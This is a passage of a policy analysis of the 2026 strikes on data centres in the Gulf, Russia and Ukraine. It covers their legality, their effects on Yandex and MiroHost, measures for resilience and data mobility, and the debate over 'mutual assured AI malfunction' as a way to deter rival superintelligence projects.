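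Companies may find it difficult to physically separate a government's computing from that of other customers. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, note that a government often buys the same cloud product as everyone else. Providers usually separate customers with access controls and software, which can stop one customer from reading another's files but cannot confine a fire to one customer's servers. Israel argues that only large technology companies can supply some of the computing power it needs. A government that accepts this argument gets better computing, but the company's other customers bear part of the risk of an attack.

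### Whether the lost data counts

A data centre is plainly an object in law, but lawyers disagree about whether the data inside it is. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law of cyber warfare, is that data is too intangible to be an object, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* explains. Mačák argues in *Military Objectives 2.0* that the law should treat data as one. Otherwise an army could delete a country's civilian records without breaking the rules that protect civilian objects.

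States disagree on whether the law of war protects data. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, and that 32 of these addressed the law of war. Some exclude data, some protect essential civilian data, and others want more study. According to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, the ICRC urged governments at a UN meeting in July 2026 to reach a shared understanding, particularly on civilian data.

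If data is not an object under the law of war, the wrecked servers in the Gulf count as damage but the records that customers lost for good do not, even if they were worth more. If data is an object, Iran should also have weighed the foreseeable loss of civilian records. Iran could reply that most customers had backups and that it could not have known which ones lacked them.

A broader definition would also have a drawback for civilians. If data can be a civilian object, it can also be a military objective, and UNIDIR asks whether an attacker could then destroy part of a building to destroy the military data inside.

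### What lawyers have concluded

Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes "likely war crimes" because there is no public sign that the sites had a military use. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that a data centre can be a military objective but says this does not make these strikes lawful. Just Security says a definitive verdict is impossible without more information. The site's July primer on attacks on infrastructure says that civilian use of a site does not always make a strike on it unlawful, and that a remote link to military action does not make a strike lawful.

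Armed forces rarely disclose which servers they use, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to what was in the buildings. But Iran has not shown that it had grounds for the attack, and under the rule on doubt a guess was not enough. The case against Iran therefore seems much stronger than its defence, though a court would need to know what the commanders believed before convicting anyone of a war crime.

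Amazon may struggle to recover its losses through the courts. Leeds Beckett University (2026) published an article on whether investment treaties could help. These treaties often promise foreign investors "full protection and security", which requires a host government to take reasonable care to protect their property. Any claim under them would be against the UAE or Bahrain, which were themselves under attack, and national security exceptions could defeat it.

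### Insurance, bunkers and rules on moving data

The war has raised the cost of insuring data centres in the Gulf, according to Martin's article. Jabbour, in *When data centres become targets*, cites an average American construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt. At that price, the one gigawatt that OpenAI expected to take of the five-gigawatt campus in the UAE would cost about $11.7 billion to build, excluding the chips. If the full amount were insured, each percentage point added to the annual premium rate would cost about $117 million a year.

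In September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus and considering spreading the facilities out, putting some underground and making buildings blast-resistant. More than a year after the announcement, OpenAI had not signed a lease. The war may have contributed to the delay, but many other things can hold up a project of this size, so the missing lease is weak evidence of the war's effect.

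Each form of protection has drawbacks. Smaller, scattered sites can answer users' requests, but they cannot replace the large clusters of chips that companies use to train advanced AI models. Putting servers underground does not protect the power lines and cooling equipment on the surface, and damage to either can shut down the site. The UAE could also place anti-drone weapons nearby, but an enemy could lawfully target them as military objectives, and a near miss could hit the data centre.

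Moving data abroad may help more. Jabbour, who works for the World Economic Forum, describes a UAE insurance platform that needed regulators' approval to shift its work to another country because local rules required insurers to keep their data at home. He wants governments to allow temporary "emergency data mobility" in such cases. Mint reports that Ukrainian providers have backed up data on servers in the European Union. A foreign state may gain some legal authority over data stored there, but the government that let the data leave could limit this risk by encrypting the copies and keeping the keys.

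Jabbour also calls on governments to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure, and cites Britain's 2024 designation as a model. That status would have done little to stop the drones, since it mainly gives operators information and help during an emergency. It could still help if it led governments to plan for the loss of several sites at once. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026), a UN adviser says that the strikes should make Europe rethink where it puts its AI infrastructure.

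### A security claim made with drones

The IRGC and Iranian state media made the security claim, presenting Iran as a country under attack and the data centres as part of the enemy's war effort. Iran could launch the drones without any audience accepting this claim. Afterwards, it had reason to persuade foreign governments that the strikes were lawful and technology companies that more would follow. It seems to have had more success with the companies, which can leave the Gulf out of fear without accepting Iran's legal argument.

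Iran then bombed data centres and threatened more attacks, measures far outside normal politics. It claimed that the sites met the ordinary legal definition of a target, and did not openly ask for an exception to the rules. Securitisation theory is mainly about speakers who say that a threat justifies breaking rules, and it explains less about a speaker who claims that the rules already permit the attack.

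Gulf governments, cloud companies and the World Economic Forum can now point to destruction caused by the strikes when they ask for protection, which British ministers could not do in 2024. Some of the resulting changes, such as new building plans and backup rules, could make the issue one of ordinary engineering and regulation again.

### Whether strategic status attracts attack

Governments may make data centres more attractive targets by calling them strategic. An enemy can cite the national security claims in Biden's and Trump's data centre orders as a reason to attack. The idea of deterring rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them rests on similar reasoning. The list of "enemy technology infrastructure" shows that Iran already regards American companies' buildings as strategic targets.

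An official label does little to change whether a data centre is a lawful target. A speech or a listing as critical infrastructure does not show that armed forces use a particular building, and power stations and water supplies do not become lawful targets by being on the same list. The greater danger, which is not new, is that an attacker who ignores the law will use the list to choose targets.

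The evidence from the Gulf is mixed. Iran justified its strikes by alleging military use, without relying on any government's statement that the sites were strategic. The data centres it hit provided ordinary cloud services, while it only threatened Stargate UAE, which had far more publicity as a national project. This might suggest that publicity attracts threats but that attackers strike working sites within reach. However, two hits and a threat are too few to establish a pattern, and Stargate UAE was unfinished, so hitting it would have caused less disruption than hitting a working data centre.

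More cases would not necessarily settle the question, because governments tend to designate the sites that matter most, and attackers would want to hit those anyway. It would be better to find out whether attackers chose sites because of what governments had said about them, but that would require records of Iran's targeting decisions, which are secret. Without them, the claim that Iran sent drones at Amazon's data centres because officials had called such sites strategically important remains conjecture.

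Officials can still consider the risk of attack when they describe data centres. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise the civilian uses of their data centres, because an attacker must weigh the civilian harm it can foresee. A government therefore strengthens the legal case for sparing a site by saying that hospitals depend on it, although this also tells a ruthless enemy where an attack would cause suffering. If the government says its military lead depends on the site, it weakens that case and gives the enemy an excuse to attack.

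## Strikes on data centres in Russia and Ukraine

Six months after Iran's drones hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, Russia began a campaign against commercial data centres in Kyiv. In October 2026 Ukraine responded with strikes on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and rents cloud computing services to many other companies. In early December Russia was still announcing new strikes, and companies in both countries were moving their servers to safer places.

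### The exchange of strikes

Russia and Ukraine had both hit data centres before 2026. In 2022 Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centres, according to a Microsoft report cited in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity that studies pollution from war. In 2025 Ukrainian drones repeatedly struck data centres and network equipment in Russian regions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones leave Russia offline for months* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. In 2026 the strikes became far more frequent and reached the largest commercial sites.

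| Date, 2026 | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | MiroHost, Kyiv | Site destroyed, about one customer in 20 affected |
| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Site damaged, services ran from backup sites |
| 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Site shut down, several television channels off air |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown after a fire |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
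| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) | No effect on operations, according to the bank |
| 22 November | MKM Telecom, Ukraine | Server rooms hit, according to Russia |
| 2 December | Regional data centre, Dnipro | Extent of damage unknown |

The table leaves out many sites. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Russia damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies in the weeks after 23 September. One attack briefly left 100,000 Ukrainian households without internet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) lists a strike on the Russian social media company VK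 on 18 October.

CEOBS cites an NBC News estimate of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, and calls it conservative. The total depends on whether one counts strikes, buildings or companies. Separate reports give about 18 sites: three of Amazon's in the Gulf, three in Tehran, at least eight in Ukraine and four in Russia. The rest could be repeated strikes in Bahrain and strikes that Russia says it made on other Ukrainian sites.

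### What each side said it was attacking

Russia's defence ministry gives a military reason for almost every strike. CNews's *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists its claims that the De Novo data centre in Kyiv processed intelligence, New-Telco exchanged internet traffic for the Ukrainian defence ministry, and United DC handled the security services' international communications. The Russian ministry also claims that the Dnipro site supplied the army with fast internet for processing satellite images. The statements include no evidence. The ministry similarly describes warehouses in Odesa and Pryluky as stores of military cargo.

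Some of the claims may be true, since Ukraine's army uses commercial networks. But Russia called the campaign a "mandatory digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). That phrase describes cutting off the public's internet, which is a different aim from disrupting an army.

President Volodymyr Zelensky justified Ukraine's strikes mainly as retaliation. After the attack on Sasovo, he said Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to Russian strikes on its data centres, but he did not explicitly claim responsibility for the attack. Politico reported that Ukraine also meant to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. Retaliation alone would not make the strikes lawful, because both countries have joined a treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

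At first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit Yandex. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports that the Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool factory that supplies the Russian arms industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. Strikes on two more Yandex sites within three days make an accident very unlikely.

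### What stopped working in Russia

Yandex Cloud divides its network into availability zones, as Amazon does. When its Sasovo data centre lost power at about 1:31 a.m. on 8 October, the company told customers to move their work to other zones. After the third strike, the company said the remaining system was unstable and told customers to use their own disaster recovery plans, according to Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026). A source familiar with Yandex's systems told the Russian news site The Bell that the company could cope with losing one data centre, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services.

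The failures disrupted everyday services beyond Sasovo. UNN's *A blow to Putin’s digital empire* collected users' complaints about payments, taxis, food delivery and "Home with Alice", a service for controlling home devices. Yandex's maps stopped showing the live positions of buses and trams. A state-owned bus company near Moscow suspended online ticket sales, and customers of the Dodo pizza chain could not order even in its restaurants. More than 80 Yandex Cloud services had problems after the Vladimir strike, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* also reports outages in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia.

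Yandex said after the Sasovo strike that its main consumer services were still running, while users reported trouble with its email, file storage and payments. The monitoring service Detector404 logged 58,268 complaints in 24 hours, though one customer can file several. Both accounts could be right if the services were slow or failed only for some people.

Yandex had restored access to 90.47% of customer data on Yandex Cloud by 23 October and 97.16% by 10 November. The company said it could not recover the other 2.84% because the drones had wrecked the equipment and the customers had no backups on the platform, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud*. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, so the others must have lost more than 2.84% of their data. If backups covered half the data, for example, the unprotected half lost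 about 5.7%.

Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines. It also standardised a clause across its user agreements that exempts it from liability for drone attacks. It declared force majeure for its cloud customers from 8 October to 18 November, which suspended its usual service guarantees. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* reports the company as saying that key services had returned by 23 October and that it charged nothing for that month. All these recovery figures come from Yandex, which has a reason to reassure its customers.

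### Whether the supercomputers survived

Yandex trained its AI models partly on three supercomputers: Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo, and Galushkin at Vladimir. All three use Nvidia A100 chips, which American sanctions prevent Russia from buying openly. Chervonenkis, the most powerful, ranked 19th in the world in November 2021 and 101st in June 2026. It fell without being damaged, because owners elsewhere bought newer machines and Yandex could not.

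The independent Russian outlet T-Invariant concluded that the strikes had put all three out of service indefinitely. The data centres cool their servers with outside air. According to T-Invariant's investigation, summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), the cooling system drew soot into the racks, causing short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and replacing ruined chips could take years.

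Yandex said in late October that none of the three supercomputers had suffered damage and that it was setting them up at new sites, but it gave no date for switching them back on, according to CNews's *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026). Nobody outside the company has reported inspecting them. Soot damage is plausible, but T-Invariant's account of the chips seems to rest on specialists' judgement, while Yandex has commercial and political reasons to play down its losses. In both accounts, the machines stopped. Russia lost weeks or months of their use if Yandex is right, or computing power that it can't easily replace if T-Invariant is.

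The loss would matter more to Russia than to the international competition over AI. Connor Martin's Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. Sberbank, which develops its own models, puts the gap at six to nine months. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that the industry was already short of chips and electricity. Yandex uses some servers to answer users' requests by day and to train models at night, so losing a site can reduce capacity for both.

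### The claim about Russian bots

Charts from Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of web traffic, showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling sharply after the strikes. Many people on social media took this as proof that Ukraine had silenced Russian troll farms. A Czech member of the European Parliament shared a chart that appeared to show activity around Germany's far-right AfD party collapsing, in a post viewed more than four million times. On 12 October Zelensky told a conference in Warsaw that it had become easier to breathe on social media.

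The chart does not support the claim. Ilya Lozovsky, an editor at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, explained that the chart measures things such as the requests a search engine sends when it scans websites. A damaged search engine sends fewer requests. Cloudflare reported that the bot traffic had moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. Independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

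### How MiroHost kept most of its customers online

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in Scientific American on a strike that hit the Kyiv data centre of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost. The company's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, drove there on 23 September and found black smoke and a police cordon. His staff had been in a shelter elsewhere. The strike affected only about one customer in 20, because MiroHost had already reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to take over from its Ukrainian servers. This had in effect doubled the computing capacity available to the company.

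A calculation with invented numbers shows why few companies in peacetime do the same. Suppose a second set of capacity costs one unit a year, and losing the only site would cost ten units of business. If the spare capacity prevents 95% of that loss, as MiroHost's results suggest, it pays for itself when the chance of the site being destroyed exceeds about 10.5% a year (1 ÷ 9.5). A hosting company in Kyiv could easily have thought its risk was higher. At a risk of 1% a year, spare capacity would pay for itself only if the loss were more than about 105 times its yearly cost.

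Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers already offer ways to spread work between regions, but many customers don't use them because of the cost and technical difficulty. Yandex's customers without backups seem to have made the same choice. MiroHost's method suits websites better than AI training, because a company would have to duplicate thousands of scarce chips to protect a training cluster this way.

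### Copies of the state abroad

Until 2022 Ukrainian law required the government to keep its data on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law about a week before the full-scale invasion, and ministries copied their records to commercial clouds hosted elsewhere in Europe. Amazon sent portable storage devices to carry some of the data out and has said it helped to save more than ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes). The copies meant that land and tax records would survive if a strike destroyed the servers in Ukraine.

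In 2017, while at peace, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases, such as its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg government data centre. The agreement gives this "data embassy" protections modelled on those of a diplomatic mission, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the Estonian part of the site without Estonia's consent.

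Ukraine's approach was quick and let it use the large clouds' spare capacity, but it made the state depend on American companies, which are subject to orders from American courts and presidents. Estonia kept more legal control, but it needed a treaty, a willing host and years of preparation. A government could keep its most sensitive registers abroad under a treaty and put everything else in commercial clouds.

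Copies of data stored abroad help a country only if it can still reach them. Ukraine's fibre routes cross its land borders with friendly states. If China cut most of Taiwan's international cables, records stored in Japan would survive, but people in Taiwan might be unable to use them until ships had repaired the cables. An island therefore needs working copies at home as well as abroad.

### Laws that keep data at home

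Many governments require companies to store certain data inside the country, so that domestic courts and police can reach it and foreign ones can't. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015. Companies have been able to send some copies abroad but must keep the main database in Russia. The government has also blocked foreign services and pushed people towards domestic ones, which left Russians with fewer alternatives when Yandex failed.

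These laws protect a country from foreign subpoenas by keeping its data at home, where a neighbour's drones can reach it. After the strikes, Russian businesses and their government discussed building data centres in countries that Moscow considers friendly, according to the news outlet RBC. That would reduce the military danger but give up some of the legal control that the "sovereign internet" policy was meant to secure.

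Russia is large enough to reduce the conflict between the two aims. Novosibirsk, in Siberia, is about 2,800 kilometres from Moscow, so a round trip through optical fibre takes at least 28 milliseconds (2 × 2,800 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond), and somewhat more over real routes. Most services can tolerate that delay, and it hardly affects AI training. Yandex says it is spreading its cloud over new independent sites in different Russian regions. Estonia and the Gulf states have no territory as remote as Siberia, so they would have to place data centres in other countries to get similar distance.

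### Screens, nets and permission to shoot

Data centre operators have long focused on keeping out intruders and maintaining power. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that they could also build screens around generators and ventilation units, and hang nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect approaching drones.

Protecting the outdoor equipment makes sense because servers can't run without power and cooling. If T-Invariant is right about the soot, operators also need a way to close the air intakes during a fire, which a screen doesn't provide. Olshansky points out that no fire suppression system can withstand a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone, and he thinks putting data centres deep underground is hardly realistic. But Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground.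 They may mean different things, since a government can move a few essential systems underground more easily than a hosting company can move its whole operation.

Stokel-Walker explains that aviation law generally forbids anyone, including a data centre's owner, to jam a drone's signals or shoot it down without official permission. In the United States, a drone counts as an aircraft, and destroying one can be a federal crime. Jamming also does not work against newer drones that fly without a radio link. Owners can buy sensors and nets, but they depend on the state for active defence, which gives them a practical reason to want their buildings on a protected list.

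In August 2026 Vladimir Putin gave the Russian state the power to take control of critical infrastructure that it judges poorly protected against drones. The Kremlin had also told data centre operators to prepare for attacks, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). After October the digital and defence ministries discussed how to protect data centres, according to ServerNews, a Russian computing hardware site.

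### Smoke over residential districts

When the Vladimir site caught fire, the authorities evacuated the people living nearest to it. The regional governor said drones had also knocked out two substations supplying 5,000 residents. CEOBS argues that press coverage of such strikes has focused on lost services and neglected pollution. It counts more than 12,000 data centres in 179 countries, many of them near large populations, and says the pollution risk to their neighbours is poorly understood.

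CEOBS warns that measurements are missing, but does not claim to have shown that a strike poisoned anybody. T-Invariant's account describes smoke that could ruin servers, and that smoke would also have drifted over nearby homes. Researchers could learn a good deal by testing soil, water and air around the sites that have already burned.

### Retaliation in place of a speech

British ministers declared data centres critical before any in Britain had been bombed, whereas in the war between Russia and Ukraine officials justified attacks on them afterwards. Russia's defence ministry described each building it hit as part of the Ukrainian war effort, and Zelensky presented Ukraine's strikes as retaliation. Neither had to persuade a parliament or a regulator before launching the drones. Whatever they thought of the official reasons, company managers and their customers had to respond, and they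 moved servers and bought backups.

In securitisation theory, speech turns something into a security matter, but here retaliation played much of that role. By striking Yandex, Ukraine showed that it thought data centres were worth using scarce long-range drones on, and Russian officials treated them as something to defend. A strike proves that the attacker considers a target useful, but not that losing it would threaten a country's survival, and the record so far suggests that it would not. Russia lost two large data centres and part of a third within four days, and Yandex said its key services were back about two weeks later. Lawson's doubt that an infrastructure failure could bring down a society has held up in this case, although a longer campaign might do more harm.

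Putin's August decree may have given Russian data centres a security status two months before the Yandex strikes, though after years of Ukrainian drone attacks on refineries and power stations. The decree gave the state an exceptional power over private property, but whether it covers data centres depends on what officials count as critically important. Ukraine had treated its government records as a wartime concern since 2022, and the strikes of 2026 extended that concern to commercial buildings that hold shops' databases and television feeds.

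The strategist Phillips O'Brien argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that armies will now regard data centres as effective and legitimate targets, and that states will also attack them in conflicts short of war. His argument relies partly on the effect of such attacks on information warfare, for which the evidence is weak. In a possible early case, somebody tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius on 18 October. Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely targeting equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army uses.

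Zelensky's word "mirror" also implies that Ukraine's strikes should stop when Russia's do. Russia's defence ministry has shown no sign of ending its attacks. In a statement carried by the Volgograd news site v102.ru in early December, it claimed to have destroyed another data centre, in Vyshhorod, north of Kyiv, along with two electricity substations.

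## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening their data centres

Iran, Russia and Ukraine bombed data centres in wars that had already begun. In March 2025, a year before the first strikes in the Gulf, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states threaten each other's AI projects in peacetime, so that none would try to dominate the others. It called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

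Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt ran Google and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

### The argument step by step

By superintelligence the three men mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

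1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, so a rival's bid for it threatens a state's survival.
2. Rivals can tell when such a bid is under way.
3. Rivals can disable the project.
4. They would do so despite the risk of war.
5. Each side expects this, so neither makes the bid, and the balance is stable.

The threatened responses escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. The early steps give the other side a chance to back down.

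To keep the balance stable, Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, learn to distinguish those from ordinary AI services, and work towards inspections. They recommend building large AI data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city. Remote sites would make the threat more believable, because a government is more likely to order a strike that kills few people. The government would also have less civilian harm to weigh under the law of war.

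Many data centres are now in populated areas. Defense.info counts more than 300 in three counties of northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon. Companies could move AI training to remote areas more easily than services that need quick responses. But a company that uses the same servers for both, as Yandex does, would lose some capacity by separating them.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the argument's prediction from its advice. The prediction is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China will threaten or sabotage the project. The advice is that both countries should advance slowly together under that threat. Hendrycks and colleagues defended both, but a reader could accept the prediction and still think the standoff should not be encouraged.

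### Would a lead in AI threaten a rival's survival?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole access to superhuman AI researchers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. They say an American promise to use such AI peacefully would not reassure Russia.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get so far ahead. They say that China stayed about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025 and could probably steal an American model, and that a nuclear power could protect its weapons well enough to strike back. Michael Mazarr works at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects progress to come in many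 small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant discovery would need testing, and the resulting goods would have to be manufactured.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could suddenly become decisive if AI systems did all AI research, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They add that the developer might lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger even its allies.

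The premise therefore depends on a forecast about automated research that nobody can yet check. Leaders need only believe the forecast to resort to sabotage, whether or not it is right. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to believe it when Mazarr wrote, shortly before the Gulf strikes. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest over who would put AI to use.

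### What outsiders can see

A government can count a rival's data centres from satellite pictures, but it is much harder to learn what the computers inside are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that hardware is a poor guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, because its developers owed much of their success to better algorithms. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it, and a dozen American laboratories are harder to watch than one. Spying itself may raise tension, since an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it too. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, and his centre funds it.)

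Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or it might miss a new design and do nothing.

Even with perfect information, states would still have to decide what should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis replies that this is about as late as a state could react. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. AI already speeds up AI research a little and will do so more each year, so a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as "salami slicing".

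Abecassis also found the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them, because outsiders could monitor both. This would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI.

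Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They also say that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. Their first answer is weaker than it looks, because a national blackout is obvious, while a foreign government might argue for months about whether a laboratory's research was fully automated.

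### Delay or defeat

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets for a state. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. The supply of chips depends on a few firms, and Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax".

RAND researchers, including Mazarr, replied in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training runs elsewhere, and that new methods may let it spread one run over many sites. Data centres now cluster in a few places, which favours the attacker. The American Security Project wants the United States to build more of them, partly for redundancy, which would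 gradually reduce this clustering.

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

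A delay could still be enough. If China is six months behind, an attack that delays the American project by six months restores parity. But China would have to attack again whenever the gap reopened, and the United States would have strong reason to do the same to China.

RAND's researchers also questioned whether the threat gives a state any reason to stop. A state loses its project whether it abandons it or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. This argument is strongest for money already spent, since a state that holds back early can spend the rest on something else. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined state would have to pay for protection against attack, which would leave less for research and reveal its intentions.

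### The risk of war

Attacking another country's data centre could start a war, and that risk may deter the attacker more than the threat deters the developer. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear retaliation. Most people also regard training a model as normal business and would be outraged if a country bombed a data centre to stop it.

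The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI model is neither, so attacking a data centre to stop it would not count as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so stopping it does count. They also predict that "norms will adapt to strategic realities", but governments have not yet come to see AI this way.

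Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Arnold described the likely reasoning, in which a side that thinks the other is about to attack has a reason to attack first, and each knows that the other can work this out.

The worse a government thinks a rival's dominance would be, the less evidence it needs before attacking. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the ordinary ones. They would flag 18 real bids and 98 ordinary projects, so about 16% of the flagged projects would be real bids. A government that thought domination five times as bad as the war an attack would bring would need to be more than 20% sure (1 ÷ 5), so it would hold back. Leaders who describe a rival's project as a threat to survival are in effect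 treating domination as ten times as bad. They would need to be only 10% sure, so they would attack a flagged project even though about five out of six are ordinary.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence for that risk. They argue that states would face the same temptation to strike if nobody had written about MAIM, and that agreed warnings would at least make the situation less chaotic. This is their best reply to the charge of recklessness, but it works only if announcing such a policy does not make a rival more nervous.

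### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including that a missile launch is unmistakable and visible, that its origin is clear, and that the victim can be confident of hitting back. They find that sabotage of rival AI projects clearly does not meet four of these conditions and may not meet the other three.

Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither gained anything by starting a war. MAIM requires each side to be able to attack first and succeed.

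Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They call the parallel a teaching device and say that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it does not need retaliation or even proof of who was responsible. But the parallel supplied the most reassuring evidence, that the superpowers went four decades without fighting a nuclear war. In September 2025 they instead cited the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Five months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against neighbouring states and Amazon's data centres. China is far stronger than Iran, so it might deter such an attack or retaliate on a much larger scale.

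If no one could prove who was responsible for sabotage, accidental failures would also arouse suspicion. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expected sabotage would find it as hard to accept an innocent explanation as Baltic ministers did when anchors broke their cables.

### Hardening the projects instead

The opposite policy is to make AI projects so hard to attack that nobody bothers to threaten them. In Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, each would gather as much intelligence as it could and keep up technically, and both would disperse, conceal and defend their computing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND eight weeks after the first Gulf strikes, takes a similar approach.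 In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond.

This might calm a crisis, because a government would need to be twice as sure before launching an attack that worked only half the time. With the figures above, the thresholds would rise to 40% and 20%, so an alarm that is right 16% of the time would justify neither attack. But Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese projects while hiding its own. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other's projects.

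Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, introduced a widely used scale for security against such theft. It defines each level by the strongest attacker that level should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
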